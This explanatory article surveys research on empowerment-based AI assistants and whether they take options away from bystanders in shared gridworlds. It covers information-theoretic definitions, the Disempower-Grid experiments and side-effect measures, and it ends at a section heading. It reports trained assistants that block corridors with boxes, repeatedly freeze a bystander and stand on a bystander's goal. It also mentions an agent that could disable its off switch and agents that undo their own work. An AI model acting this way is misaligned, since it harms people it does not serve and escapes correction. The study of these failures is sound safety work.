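# Whether AI assistants disempower other agents in shared environments

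## An assistant, its user and a bystander

An AI assistant is a program that acts on behalf of a person, often in places that other people also use. Suppose a scheduling assistant works for a manager in an office with three meeting rooms. Because the manager's plans change a lot, the assistant learns to reserve rooms early and hold them until the last minute, which leaves the manager free to call, move or cancel meetings. This helps the manager, but a colleague who tries to book a room finds none free all week. Nobody told the assistant to keep the colleague out, and it may have no information about the colleague. When does helping one person reduce what other people can do, and what causes that loss?

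Researchers study this question mostly in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of square cells, with three roles. The *assistant* is the AI agent that learns to help. The *user* is the person it serves. A *bystander* is another agent in the same environment whom the assistant does not serve, like the colleague in the office. In the gridworld experiments, the user and the bystander are simple programs that walk towards goals. Each agent follows a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The user and the bystander each receive a *reward* of one point for every goal of their own that they reach. A point for one takes nothing from the other, so they are not opponents, and any harm the bystander suffers does not come from the scoring.

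The assistant learns its policy by reinforcement learning. It acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards the actions that scored higher. The designer chooses the assistant's *objective*, which is what the score measures.

### Counting options in bits

Reward is a poor measure of what the colleague has lost. If the colleague wanted no meeting that week, the full calendar did not reduce their reward, but they still could not have held a meeting if they had wanted one. Measuring that kind of loss requires a little information theory.

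The basic quantity is *mutual information*: how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one fair yes-or-no question. In the notation of Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, it is

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Let $A$ be an agent's action and $S$ the state that follows. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the action, and the second is what remains once the action is known. If different actions reliably lead to different outcomes, the difference is large. An agent with a hundred actions that all end the same way has zero bits, however busy it looks.

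Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire turned this into a measure of control in 2005. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, define *empowerment* as the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will sense later:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, and $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent senses after them. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the action sequences, so empowerment describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. If every action has one certain outcome, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

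Klyubin and his colleagues proposed empowerment as a general-purpose drive for animals and robots that nobody would have to redesign for each new task; AI assistants were not part of the original motivation. A bacterium in a sugary spot, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank all have more possible futures than their less fortunate peers, and the researchers proposed that one quantity could measure this in all three. In their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, they state the rule as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

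*Effective empowerment* drops the maximum. The term comes from Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, who compute the information under the policies that the user and the assistant actually follow, and add it up over time:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_{\text{user}}, \pi_{\text{assistant}}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, I(a_t^{\text{user}}; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

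The symbol $s^+$ stands for a state some random number of steps ahead, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later moments less weight. Because the quantity is a sum over time, an assistant that maximises it will accept a small loss of user control now in exchange for more later. The definition drops the maximum because an assistant in training sees only what the user does at present, and has no samples of the cleverer ways the user might act. The same calculation works with an assumed distribution, such as one where a person picks every move with equal probability.

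A small example shows how far apart the two measures lie. Put a bystander on an open grid with four moves, one in each direction, and look one step ahead. Four moves lead to four different cells, which makes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits on either measure. Now put boxes on two of the neighbouring cells, and let a move into a box leave the bystander where it stands. Three outcomes remain. If the bystander picks its moves uniformly at random, it reaches each open cell a quarter of the time and stays in place half of the time, and the information is

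$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

The maximum is a little higher, at $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The bystander would reach it by trying each open move a third of the time and splitting the last third between the two blocked moves, which makes the three outcomes equally likely. If the assistant can freeze the bystander, every action has the same result and both measures are zero.

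| Boxes next to the bystander | Distinct outcomes | Bits, uniformly random moves | Bits, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 4, or frozen | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is correct, although it looks like a mistake. One box blocks a cell the bystander could have moved to, but it also adds an outcome the bystander had no way to bring about before, which is standing still. Bits measure the number of different outcomes, whether or not anybody wants them. This oddity disappears if the agent can also choose to do nothing, as it can in the grid that Klyubin and colleagues used. There, an agent in the open has five one-step outcomes, or 2.32 bits, and one immovable box beside it reduces that to four outcomes, or 2 bits.

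In their grid, a box can also help or hinder an agent, depending on whether the agent can move it. Over five steps in the open, the agent can reach 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. Near a box that it cannot move, the figure falls to as little as 5.86 bits, a loss of about three cells. Near a box that it can push, and whose position it can sense, the figure rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because each arrangement of agent and box counts as a separate future.

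### Helping without knowing the goal

If an assistant knows what the user wants, the designer can reward it for bringing that about. Usually it does not know, and the standard remedy is *goal inference*, in which the assistant watches the user, works out the likely goal and acts to achieve it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) argues that this can go badly because people do not always act in the orderly way that the inference assumes, and because the assistant's list of candidate goals may be too long or may leave out the real one. The paper also raises a point about autonomy. When heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can either clear a path or carry the person, and the person might reasonably care which it does.

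Their alternative adds the user's empowerment to the assistant's objective and leaves out the user's goal. In their example, a robot operates four doors and the user is heading for C. A robot that guesses the goal wrongly opens B. A robot that tries to increase the user's empowerment opens both B and C. It gains nothing by opening A, which is too small for the user, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

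Du and colleagues compared the approaches in a gridworld with blocks that only the assistant can move. In the harder setting, the user starts in the centre with a block on every side. Goal inference did best when the assistant had two candidate goals and one of them was right. The user then always reached the goal, in 2.57 steps on average. The success rate fell to 50% when the assistant treated every cell as a possible goal, and to 55% when it had two candidates and neither was right. In the failed trials, the assistant put a block on the real goal and the user waited next to it. The waiting gave the assistant no new evidence, so this continued until the 1,000-step limit. The empowerment objective succeeded in every trial but, at 4.8 steps, was slower than goal inference at its best.

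The same group then tried the idea on 20 people playing a spacecraft-landing game with a software copilot. True empowerment took too much computation to calculate during play, so they used a rough stand-in, the spread of the craft's final positions over ten random simulations. Players landed 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the stand-in. That is decent evidence that the approach helps real people, at least in one game. But when the designers weighted the stand-in too heavily, the copilot tended to hover instead of letting the player land, because landing ends the game and removes all the player's remaining options.

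In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) came to a similar objective by studying altruism. Their agent learns to increase the number of states that another agent can reach, without being told the other agent's goal. Their example is opening a door for someone.

The approach was limited by its sampling-based estimates. Myers and colleagues found that once the grid had more than the original two obstacles, the 2020 method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They replaced the sampling with learned representations of which future states are likely to follow from each action, and the new assistant worked with up to ten obstacles. It also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, a simulated cook scored about 91 with the new assistant and 69 with a random partner.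 They did not test it with real people.

All of this work concerns one assistant and one party to be helped. In the 2020 gridworld, the assistant can move a block out of the user's way to almost anywhere, because nobody else is there for it to obstruct. Myers and colleagues state that they assume a single human, and they say that a key consideration is whom an assistant should empower, given how unequally power has been distributed in the past. They also point out that flipping a sign would produce an "assistant" that minimises someone's empowerment, which a person could use against political opponents. These concerns are about a designer who picks the wrong beneficiary or means harm. An assistant with a legitimate beneficiary and a well-meaning designer could still hurt a third person by accident, and no study focused on this possibility until 2025.

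### A second person in the room

That study began as a one-paragraph abstract for the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). Empowerment suits caregiving well, because the aim there is often to widen what a person can do for themselves and no single task defines success. But family members and caregivers may also be in a care recipient's home, and the researchers reported that optimising for one person's empowerment may inadvertently disempower others. They also said they had developed extensions of the measure that let an assistant empower one person without harming another.

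A full paper followed in November 2025. This first version placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in hand-designed gridworlds and tested four *goal-agnostic* objectives, which help the user without knowing or inferring the user's goal. The bystander lost options under all four. The remedy also looked less clear-cut than it had in the abstract. An assistant that counted both people's empowerment mostly spared the bystander, but the user earned less reward. The first version suggested that the harm came from the layouts, which contained a narrow hallway that the assistant could close with a box. The harm persisted when the two people had different goals, so a clash of goals did not seem to explain it.

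The group has since rewritten the paper under a new title and with a different emphasis. The revised version adds a theorem about when disempowerment occurs (roughly, when a bystander has less effective empowerment under the trained assistant than under a baseline one). It also replaces most of the hand-designed layouts with randomly generated ones and adds an assistant that knows the user's goal. The group concludes that the outcome depends heavily on what the assistant can do and what it is trained to pursue, as well as on the layout.

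That leaves three possible explanations, which the office with three meeting rooms can illustrate. The first is that the assistant has enough control over the environment to do damage. It can hold every room at once, and would do much less damage if it were allowed to hold only one. The second is the assistant's objective. An assistant rewarded for keeping the manager's options open will hoard rooms, whereas one rewarded for meetings held has no reason to book a room without a meeting. The third is that people's options compete. Three rooms cannot keep everybody's week open, so giving the manager more choice leaves colleagues with less, regardless of why the assistant behaves as it does.

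## How a bystander's loss of options is measured

Testing these explanations requires measuring the colleague's loss against a baseline. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the study, compares two assistants in the same environment. One has finished training, and the other follows a *reference policy*, which in the main experiments picks every action at random with equal probability.

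### The definition

The definition starts from a single moment. When the environment is in state $s$, the bystander's effective empowerment is

$$E_B^H(s;\pi_A) = I(A^B_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0 = s)$$

Here $B$ is the bystander, $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy, and $H$ is the horizon, the number of future steps the measure covers. The sequence $A^B_{0:H-1}$ contains the bystander's next $H$ actions, and $S_H$ is the state after them. The formula includes the assistant's policy because the assistant also acts during those steps, and its actions affect where the bystander's actions lead.

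The assistant also influences which states come up later. Yang and colleagues therefore add up the values over an episode, which is one run of the simulation from start to finish:

$$J_B(\pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t E_B^H(S_t;\pi_A)\Big]$$

The expectation is an average over many possible runs, and $\gamma$ again gives later moments less weight. In practice the sum stops when the episode ends. Their Definition 3.1 then subtracts one total from the other:

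$$D_B(\pi_A,\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) = J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

A positive result means that the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. Suppose an episode lasts three steps and $\gamma$ is 0.9. With the reference assistant, the bystander has 2 bits of empowerment at every step, for a discounted total of 5.42. With the trained assistant, the bystander has 2 bits, then 1, then none, for a discounted total of 2.9. The disempowerment is the difference, 2.52 bits.

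The comparison is counterfactual because one side describes what would have happened with a different assistant. The grid, the user's policy and the bystander's policy are the same on both sides, so any difference must come from the assistant. Keeping the bystander's policy fixed means that the bystander never adapts, whereas a real colleague who found every room taken would start booking earlier or complain to the manager. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and treat the fixed bystander as a starting point for work with more realistic bystanders.

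### The test grids

Yang and colleagues built a family of gridworlds, Disempower-Grid, to produce and measure this kind of loss. A designer sets the grid's size and the number of boxes and walls. The main experiments use five-by-five grids. Only the assistant can move the boxes, which block the user and the bystander. When either person reaches a goal, they receive a point and the goal reappears in another open cell. A bystander can therefore miss out on many points in one episode if a hallway is blocked.

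An *embodied* assistant occupies a cell and moves adjacent boxes, either by pushing and pulling or by pushing only. A *non-embodied* assistant has no position and can move any box on the grid to a neighbouring open cell. In one variant, it can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

The assistant learns through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. An empowerment-trained assistant's reward at each time step is the user's effective empowerment. The researchers record the bystander's empowerment but don't use it in training.

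In the revised version, the user and the bystander follow fixed planners, which are programs that work out a route to the current goal. In the first version, they were learners, like the assistant. The researchers trained them beside an assistant that moved at random, then froze their policies and trained the assistant. The user and the bystander might therefore have received less reward beside the trained assistant only because its behaviour was unfamiliar. Planners avoid this problem because they do not learn.

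The horizon is three steps, which is long for such a small grid. With nothing in the way, 21 of the 25 cells lie within three steps of the centre, but only 10 lie within three steps of a corner. A box that closes a distant hallway may therefore not affect a bystander's empowerment at first, and the loss appears in the sum once the bystander comes near the hallway.

### From the definition to the program

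To estimate empowerment, the program plays out random continuations and counts the results, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. The published algorithm works as follows for a bystander in a given state:

1. Copy the state, including the positions of all the agents and boxes.
2. Make the bystander take one particular first action, while every other agent moves at random.
3. For the remaining steps up to the horizon, let all the agents move at random, including the bystander.
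4. Record the cell where the bystander ends up. Repeat this for many continuations and for each possible first action.
5. Calculate the entropy of the final cells overall, and subtract the average entropy that remains once the first action is known.

The result estimates how much the bystander's first move reveals about its position three steps later. Chance differences between actions in a finite sample tend to make this estimate slightly too high, although some of that error should cancel when one policy's total is subtracted from the other's.

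This algorithm calculates a different quantity from the one in the definition. It varies only the bystander's first action instead of covering the whole sequence, and it has the assistant move at random instead of following its trained policy.

The difference in size is easy to calculate in a simple case where a bystander is far from any edge or other agent, picks each of its four moves with equal probability, and stays where it is when a move is blocked.

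| Bystander's surroundings | Bits in all three moves | Bits in the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 3.62 | 0.62 |
| Long corridor, one cell wide | 2.33 | 0.30 |
| Boxed in on all four sides | 0 | 0 |

Both versions put the three situations in the same order. But moving from open floor to a corridor reduces the bystander's bits by 36% on one calculation and 51% on the other, so a percentage fall means little without knowing which calculation produced it. Measuring one action at a time has a precedent in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, whose definition also concerns the information in a single action. The revised version nevertheless presents its sequence-based quantity as the one that earlier work used.

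Using random moves for the bystander is a sensible departure from the definition, which, read literally, takes the bystander's actions from its own policy. A planner that always takes the same shortest route has almost no uncertainty about its next moves, and actions that are certain in advance carry no information. Under that reading, a bystander walking freely to its goal would have close to zero bits. Using random moves avoids this absurd result because it measures what would happen if the bystander tried other things.

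Random moves by the assistant are harder to defend. If the code does what the published algorithm describes, the estimated empowerment $\hat{E}_B$ depends only on the state. The trained policy affects the result only through the states that it brings about:

$$\hat{D}_B = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \hat{E}_B(S_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \hat{E}_B(S_t)\Big]$$

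The experiments would then measure the situations the assistant puts the bystander in, but not how the assistant would respond to the bystander's next move. This is mostly adequate for boxes, because a box in a doorway is part of the state and will usually still be there a few random moves later. The same goes for freezing, as long as the copied state includes the time left on the freeze.

If an embodied assistant has learned to stand in a hallway and never move, it still wanders off in the simulated continuations, so the bystander appears to have more options than it really has. The measure can also understate the bystander's options when an assistant reliably steps aside for people, because its simulated copy gets in their way. The published results could still be right about which layouts harm bystanders, but they would be weaker evidence about assistants that do harm through their reactions.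 If the same program supplies the training score, the assistant learns to create good situations for the user but gets no direct reward for responding well to what the user does next.

### Two criteria for one word

In the first version of the study, the researchers identified disempowerment by comparing empowerment late in training with empowerment early in training, without a separate reference assistant. For each person, they subtracted the average empowerment over the first five epochs (rounds of learning) from the average over the last five. They labelled a layout as disempowering if the user's empowerment had risen and the bystander's had fallen.

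An untrained assistant behaves roughly at random, so this baseline resembles the later one. But an assistant that learns quickly may already be blocking the bystander by the third epoch. The baseline then includes some of the harm, and the measured fall is too small. The earlier criterion also requires the user to gain, so unlike Definition 3.1, it excludes cases where the assistant shuts the bystander in and does nothing useful for the user.

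Neither criterion includes a minimum loss, so the label "disempowered" can mislead. In the first version, when the researchers trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment, about half of 106 layouts still counted as "disempowered". In those layouts, the bystander's average empowerment was 0.59% below its level with a random assistant, a difference that was not statistically significant.

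The rates in the two versions are not comparable, because the criterion, the layouts and the policies of the two people all changed. In the first version, disempowerment occurred in 106 of 110 rearrangements of a single hand-made layout. In the revised version, it occurred in 27 to 96% of randomly generated layouts, depending on the condition. A difference between these rates is therefore not evidence that assistants have become more or less harmful.

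### Side effects and harm

Measures of an agent's unwanted effects existed before anyone applied empowerment to bystanders. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from the idea that a careless agent makes some states of the world harder to get back to. Their measure, *relative reachability*, compares the present state of the world, $s_{\text{now}}$, with a baseline state, $s_{\text{base}}$:

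$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\max\{0,\; R(s_{\text{base}},x)-R(s_{\text{now}},x)\}$$

$R(s,x)$ is how easily the agent can get from state $s$ to state $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already at $x$ and 0 if the agent can never get there. The measure averages losses in $R$ over all $N$ states and ignores gains. Breaking one vase rules out every state in which that vase is whole, and breaking a hundred vases rules out many more states, so the penalty grows with the damage.

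Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with a set of invented reward functions. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises an action according to how much it changes the score the agent could get on each function, compared with doing nothing. The invented rewards need not resemble anything the designer cares about, and five random ones sufficed in their gridworld tests. The method penalises gains as well as losses. Otherwise an agent could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying switched on raises the scores it could get.

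Both methods measure the acting agent's prospects. The test grids contain people, such as a diner waiting for sushi and a person pacing back and forth, but they are treated only as moving objects in the environment, and no one calculated what they could still do.

*Counterfactual harm* does start from the affected person. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare how well off the person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had taken some default action:

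$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U(\text{default outcome}) - U(\text{actual outcome})\}\big]$$

$U$ is the person's utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for them. The expectation averages over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen.

The differences matter most when an outcome is still possible but the bystander's actions no longer bring it about. Suppose the manager's assistant takes over the booking page and gives the colleague each of the three rooms in turn, regardless of which one the colleague clicks on. The colleague still uses every room over the week but can no longer choose when to use each one.

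| Measure | Whose prospects it covers | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | The assistant's | No loss, since the assistant can still produce every arrangement |
| Attainable utility preservation | The assistant's | Any change in the assistant's own prospects, but not the colleague's loss |
| Counterfactual harm | The colleague's | A loss only if the colleague ends up worse off than under the default |
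| Definition 3.1 | The colleague's | A loss of up to 1.58 bits per choice, from three rooms to none |
| The estimator, with a random assistant | The colleague's | A smaller loss, or none, since a random assistant would often leave the clicks alone |

Yang and colleagues give this kind of case as their main reason for using empowerment. The definition of empowerment handles it well, but the last row shows that the estimator may not. Part of the difference between the measures also comes from which agent they cover. Franzmeyer and colleagues had already counted the states that another agent can reach, and such a count would detect the loss of options when a bystander is behind a locked door. It would miss the loss in the booking page case, because the colleague does end up in every room.

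Empowerment also fails to capture some losses. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the number of bits can stay the same when an agent destroys one option and creates another. If an assistant blocks the bystander's way to the exit but opens the way to an equally large storeroom, the bystander's empowerment is unchanged. Relative reachability, computed for the bystander, would show the loss of the exit because it is measured for each state separately.

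Turner and colleagues object that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding", meaning the way a designer divides behaviour into actions. For example, if moves are chosen at random, a bystander in the open with four moves has 2 bits of empowerment one step ahead. Adding a fifth move that also goes up lowers the figure to 1.92 bits, though the bystander can still reach all the same places. In Disempower-Grid, the bystander has the same moves with both assistants, so this problem doesn't affect the sign of the comparison. It would be a serious problem when comparing a bystander who clicks through a calendar with one who writes emails.

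Averages can also obscure harm. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Four in five patients recover with either, but one in ten patients given the second treatment dies from it and would have lived untreated. Comparing average outcomes does not distinguish the treatments, because the difference in expected utility equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Definition 3.1 is also a difference of averages, so if an assistant traps the bystander in half of all episodes and frees it from an existing trap in the other half, the total can come to zero. Measuring the harm alone would require matching individual runs, with the same random events under both assistants, and adding up only the losses.

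### What to compare the assistant with

The choice of baseline can affect whether a loss is attributed to the assistant, as well as the size of the loss. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents penalised for lost reachability relative to the start took it off the belt. When the researchers instead used what would have happened if the agent had done nothing as the baseline, the agents left the sushi alone. For bystanders, a starting-state baseline would attribute to the assistant losses that other people cause, for instance when the user stops in a hallway and blocks the way.

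Comparing with inaction can also give an agent a reason to undo its own work. In another grid, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation, and some agents put it back on the belt after collecting the reward. The remedy, which Turner and colleagues also use, is to restart the comparison at every step so that each action counts only once. Definition 3.1 instead runs its reference policy from the beginning of the episode. That is reasonable for assessing behavior after the fact, but a designer who turned the definition into a training penalty would have to check whether the assistant had learned to undo useful work in the same way.

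Doing nothing is not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where a moment of inaction causes a crash.

In Disempower-Grid, an inactive embodied assistant still takes up a cell. If that cell is in a hallway, the assistant blocks the bystander, and this effect would be detectable only by comparison with a baseline that has no assistant. For a non-embodied assistant, being inactive has the same effect as being absent.

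Yang and colleagues describe a uniformly random assistant as an unbiased reference. It favours neither person, but it disturbs the environment by shuffling boxes and, if it can, sometimes freezing the bystander. The trained assistant therefore counts as harmful only if it does more damage than the random one. Giving the assistant more powerful actions also changes the baseline, which complicates the comparison of weak and strong assistants in the 400-layout experiment.

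A random assistant can also help by accident. Suppose the bystander starts the episode behind a box. An inactive assistant leaves it there, with an average of 1 bit per step. A random assistant occasionally moves the box, which raises the average to 1.2, and a trained one moves it less often and reaches 1.1. The trained assistant therefore disempowers the bystander compared with the random one but helps it compared with the inactive one. Choosing between these comparisons requires judging whether failing to free someone counts as taking something from them, which can't be settled by a formula.

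Richens and colleagues let the default depend on the question. The natural comparison is a placebo when measuring the harm from a drug, and standard medical care when measuring the harm from a negligent doctor. For the scheduling assistant, the equivalent might be how a competent human secretary books rooms. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers another alternative, a default level of utility. For options, this would mean setting a minimum the colleague is entitled to, such as one bookable room each day, and counting a loss whenever the assistant pushes them below it.

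## The view that control over the environment causes the loss

The first version of the study favoured the assistant's control over the environment as the explanation. Yang and colleagues hypothesised that a bystander loses options when the assistant can influence a limited resource that the bystander needs, such as a hallway. The bystander and the person the assistant is helping don't have to be rivals for this to happen.

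Half of this hypothesis follows directly from the definition of disempowerment. Let $x$ stand for everything that affects where the bystander can go and what it tries to do, including the positions of the boxes and the user. Suppose the assistant's action $a_A$ never changes how $x$ develops:

$$P(x' \mid x, a_B, a_A) = P(x' \mid x, a_B) \quad \text{for every } a_A$$

An assistant needs some control over the environment, direct or through its user, to disempower a bystander. Without it, the bystander's future is the same under every assistant policy, so the disempowerment is exactly zero. For example, a scheduling assistant that can read the calendar but not write to it cannot keep a colleague out of a room unless the manager who uses it acts on what it reports.

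The other half, that control over a scarce resource is enough, is harder to establish. The best argument for it is that an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment is not scored on the bystander's options. If closing a hallway raises the user's empowerment by a hundredth of a bit and lowers the bystander's by two bits, closing it scores higher. If two actions help the user equally, they score the same even if one of them closes the hallway. The more things the assistant can move, lock or reserve, the more often these situations will come up.

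The same reasoning applies to agents that are not assisting anyone. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a gridworld workshop where agents collect tools and materials and build things in a factory. An agent that carries a tool around for its whole shift stops anyone else from using it, even if it finished with the tool hours ago. Returning the tool takes some effort, which an agent rewarded only for its own work has no reason to make.

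### What the assistant did with its control

To test the hypothesis, Yang and colleagues designed four layouts by hand, each for an assistant with different abilities. The first assistant could push and pull adjacent boxes, and the second could only push them. The third could move any box on the grid. The fourth could also freeze the bystander for a few steps.

In the clearest case, the assistant learned to push a box into a corridor, which cut off the bystander. Yang and colleagues note that leaving the corridor open would have helped the user just as much, so this is good evidence that people can lose options to an assistant even when their interests don't really conflict with the user's.

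It is unclear why the assistant learned to block the corridor if blocking it did nothing for the user. The corridor may simply have been a convenient place to put a box. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that was rewarded, so an assistant that happened to free the user this way early in training could have kept doing it. Alternatively, keeping the bystander away may have slightly raised the user's measured empowerment without making any practical difference to the user. The first possibility fits the control explanation well, while the second would attribute much of the loss to the objective.

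In the revised version, Yang and colleagues looked more closely at how each set of abilities can do damage. For each kind of assistant, they examined sample runs from the worst layout, this time among randomly generated layouts.

The assistant that could push and pull boxes created its own bottleneck. It moved boxes that had been out of the way along the sides of the grid to form a narrow gap, then stood there until the user started to move in that direction. A designer therefore cannot rule out this kind of harm by checking the original layout for corridors. But the results varied a lot across training runs, and the gap did not appear consistently.

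Removing the assistant's ability to pull boxes gives it less control and prevents some harmful actions, but also makes its mistakes harder to reverse. The push-only assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and could not pull them back. It then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to get there.

The assistant that could move any box caused the bystander's loss by doing nothing. The bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because freeing the bystander never benefited the user. This case fits the control explanation poorly, because an assistant that couldn't move boxes would have left the bystander in the same position. The bystander counts as disempowered only because the random reference assistant sometimes lets it out.

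The assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move while the user was nearby. Freezing works without a hallway or a box because the scarce resource is the bystander's own ability to move. In these generated layouts, each freeze lasts three steps. If the assistant can renew each freeze as soon as it ends, 17 freezes would immobilise the bystander for a whole 50-step episode and leave the assistant 33 actions for helping the user.

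### Moving the key and the goal

Because a result from a single hand-made layout could be a fluke, Yang and colleagues generated 110 variations of the push-and-pull layout by changing the positions of a key and a goal. An agent received a reward only if it picked up the key before entering the goal. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 variations (96%). In the other four, the goal was in the hallway.

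These exceptions support the control explanation because it would predict them. In most variations, the hallway is only a route to somewhere else, so the assistant can put a box there and still leave the user plenty of room. When the goal is in the hallway, people have to go into it. If the user is one of them, a box there would get in the user's way too, so an assistant trained to help the user would have a reason to keep the hallway clear, which would also protect the bystander. In the office example, the colleague can always get into a room that the manager insists on keeping open to everyone.

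That explanation is plausible, but there are only four cases, and the way the researchers classified the layouts allows another. The first version's criterion also required the user to gain, so a layout could be an exception because the assistant failed to help the user, even if the bystander still lost options. Data on both people's empowerment in the four exceptions, and on where the boxes ended up, would help tell these explanations apart.

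The 106 positive results also provide less evidence than 106 independent results would. The assistant could not observe either person's goal, so moving the key or the goal affected its training only by changing where the people walked. The walls and the assistant's abilities stayed the same. The experiment provides good evidence that the harm does not depend on a particular arrangement of goals, but much less evidence about how often assistants would do harm in other buildings.

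### The mathematics of a closed passage

The effect of closing a bottleneck can be calculated. Suppose a box confines the bystander to a region of $k$ cells. If only the bystander's position counts, as in the published algorithm, its effective empowerment cannot exceed the information needed to pick out one of those cells:

$$E_B^H(s;\pi_A) \le \log_2 k$$

Let $\bar{E}$ be the bystander's empowerment per step under the reference assistant, which is constant in this simplified case. If the passage stays closed for $T$ steps, the loss over that time is at least

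$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\bar{E}-\log_2 k\right)$$

For example, suppose the bystander has 3 bits per step under the reference assistant, but the trained assistant shuts it in a four-cell room for 40 steps, where it has at most 2 bits per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Yang and colleagues used in training, the discounted loss is at least 33 bits.

This bound is useful only for small regions. If the assistant shuts the bystander in a room of 12 cells, the limit is 3.58 bits, which is above the 3 bits in the example, so the bound doesn't guarantee any loss. The bystander may still be unable to reach its goal, so closing a passage can eliminate all its reward while barely changing its measured empowerment, especially when empowerment is measured over only three steps.

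The revised version presents bottlenecks, covered in Proposition A.2, as a special case of a more general theorem about actions that help the user and hurt the bystander. Closing a passage counts as such an action only if, relative to the reference assistant, it raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least some positive amount $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least some positive amount $\delta_B$. If the assistant does this often enough, and the bystander does not gain enough elsewhere to make up for it, the bystander loses overall.

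This claim is weaker than the original hypothesis, because it covers only an assistant that does close the passage. The hypothesis was that an assistant will disempower a bystander if it is able to close a passage the bystander needs. The mathematics doesn't show that an assistant able to close the passage will do so. Yang and colleagues now say that disempowerment depends on how often the assistant chooses harmful actions, and that the opportunity alone doesn't determine whether it happens.

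The condition on the user's gain is also easier to meet than it sounds, because it compares the assistant with a random one, which may take a long time to free a trapped user. For example, one way of freeing the user might leave a box in the corridor, while another leaves it against a wall. Both are much better for the user than random behaviour, so the first meets the condition even though the second would have helped just as much. The formal definition can therefore classify an action as a trade-off when no trade-off was necessary.

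### How far the layouts decide the result

Yang and colleagues acknowledge three limitations of the hand-made experiments. They designed the layouts themselves, the user starts out trapped, and disempowerment in these layouts requires a bottleneck.

The first limitation matters because researchers who want to show that an effect is possible will naturally build environments where it is likely. That is a sensible way to begin, and it is enough to refute the claim that helping one person is always harmless to others. But we can learn little from a five-by-five grid with a narrow hallway and movable boxes about how common such environments are.

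The trapped user comes from earlier work on assistance by Du and colleagues, who boxed in their simulated person at the start because people need help most when trapped. With a bystander present, a trapped start gives the assistant a more urgent reason to move boxes than an open start would, and every box it takes away from the user has to go somewhere else. Yang and colleagues say a trapped start is "not strictly necessary" for disempowerment, but the generator for their later layouts also begins by finding a cell where boxes can trap the user.

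The need for a bottleneck is the most serious limitation of the control explanation. A bottleneck fits the hypothesis, since a hallway is a limited resource. But if every layout in the experiment contains one, the results cannot show what a powerful assistant would do in a layout without one. A better test would compare the same assistant in these layouts and in open grids where each person has several routes to everything they need.

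Each of the four sets of abilities also had its own layout. If the bystander lost more options in the freezing layout than in the pushing layout, the cause could be the ability to freeze or the arrangement of walls and boxes. Separating these effects requires testing each set of abilities in many layouts, which was one purpose of the later experiment with 400 layouts.

### Earlier assistants with less control

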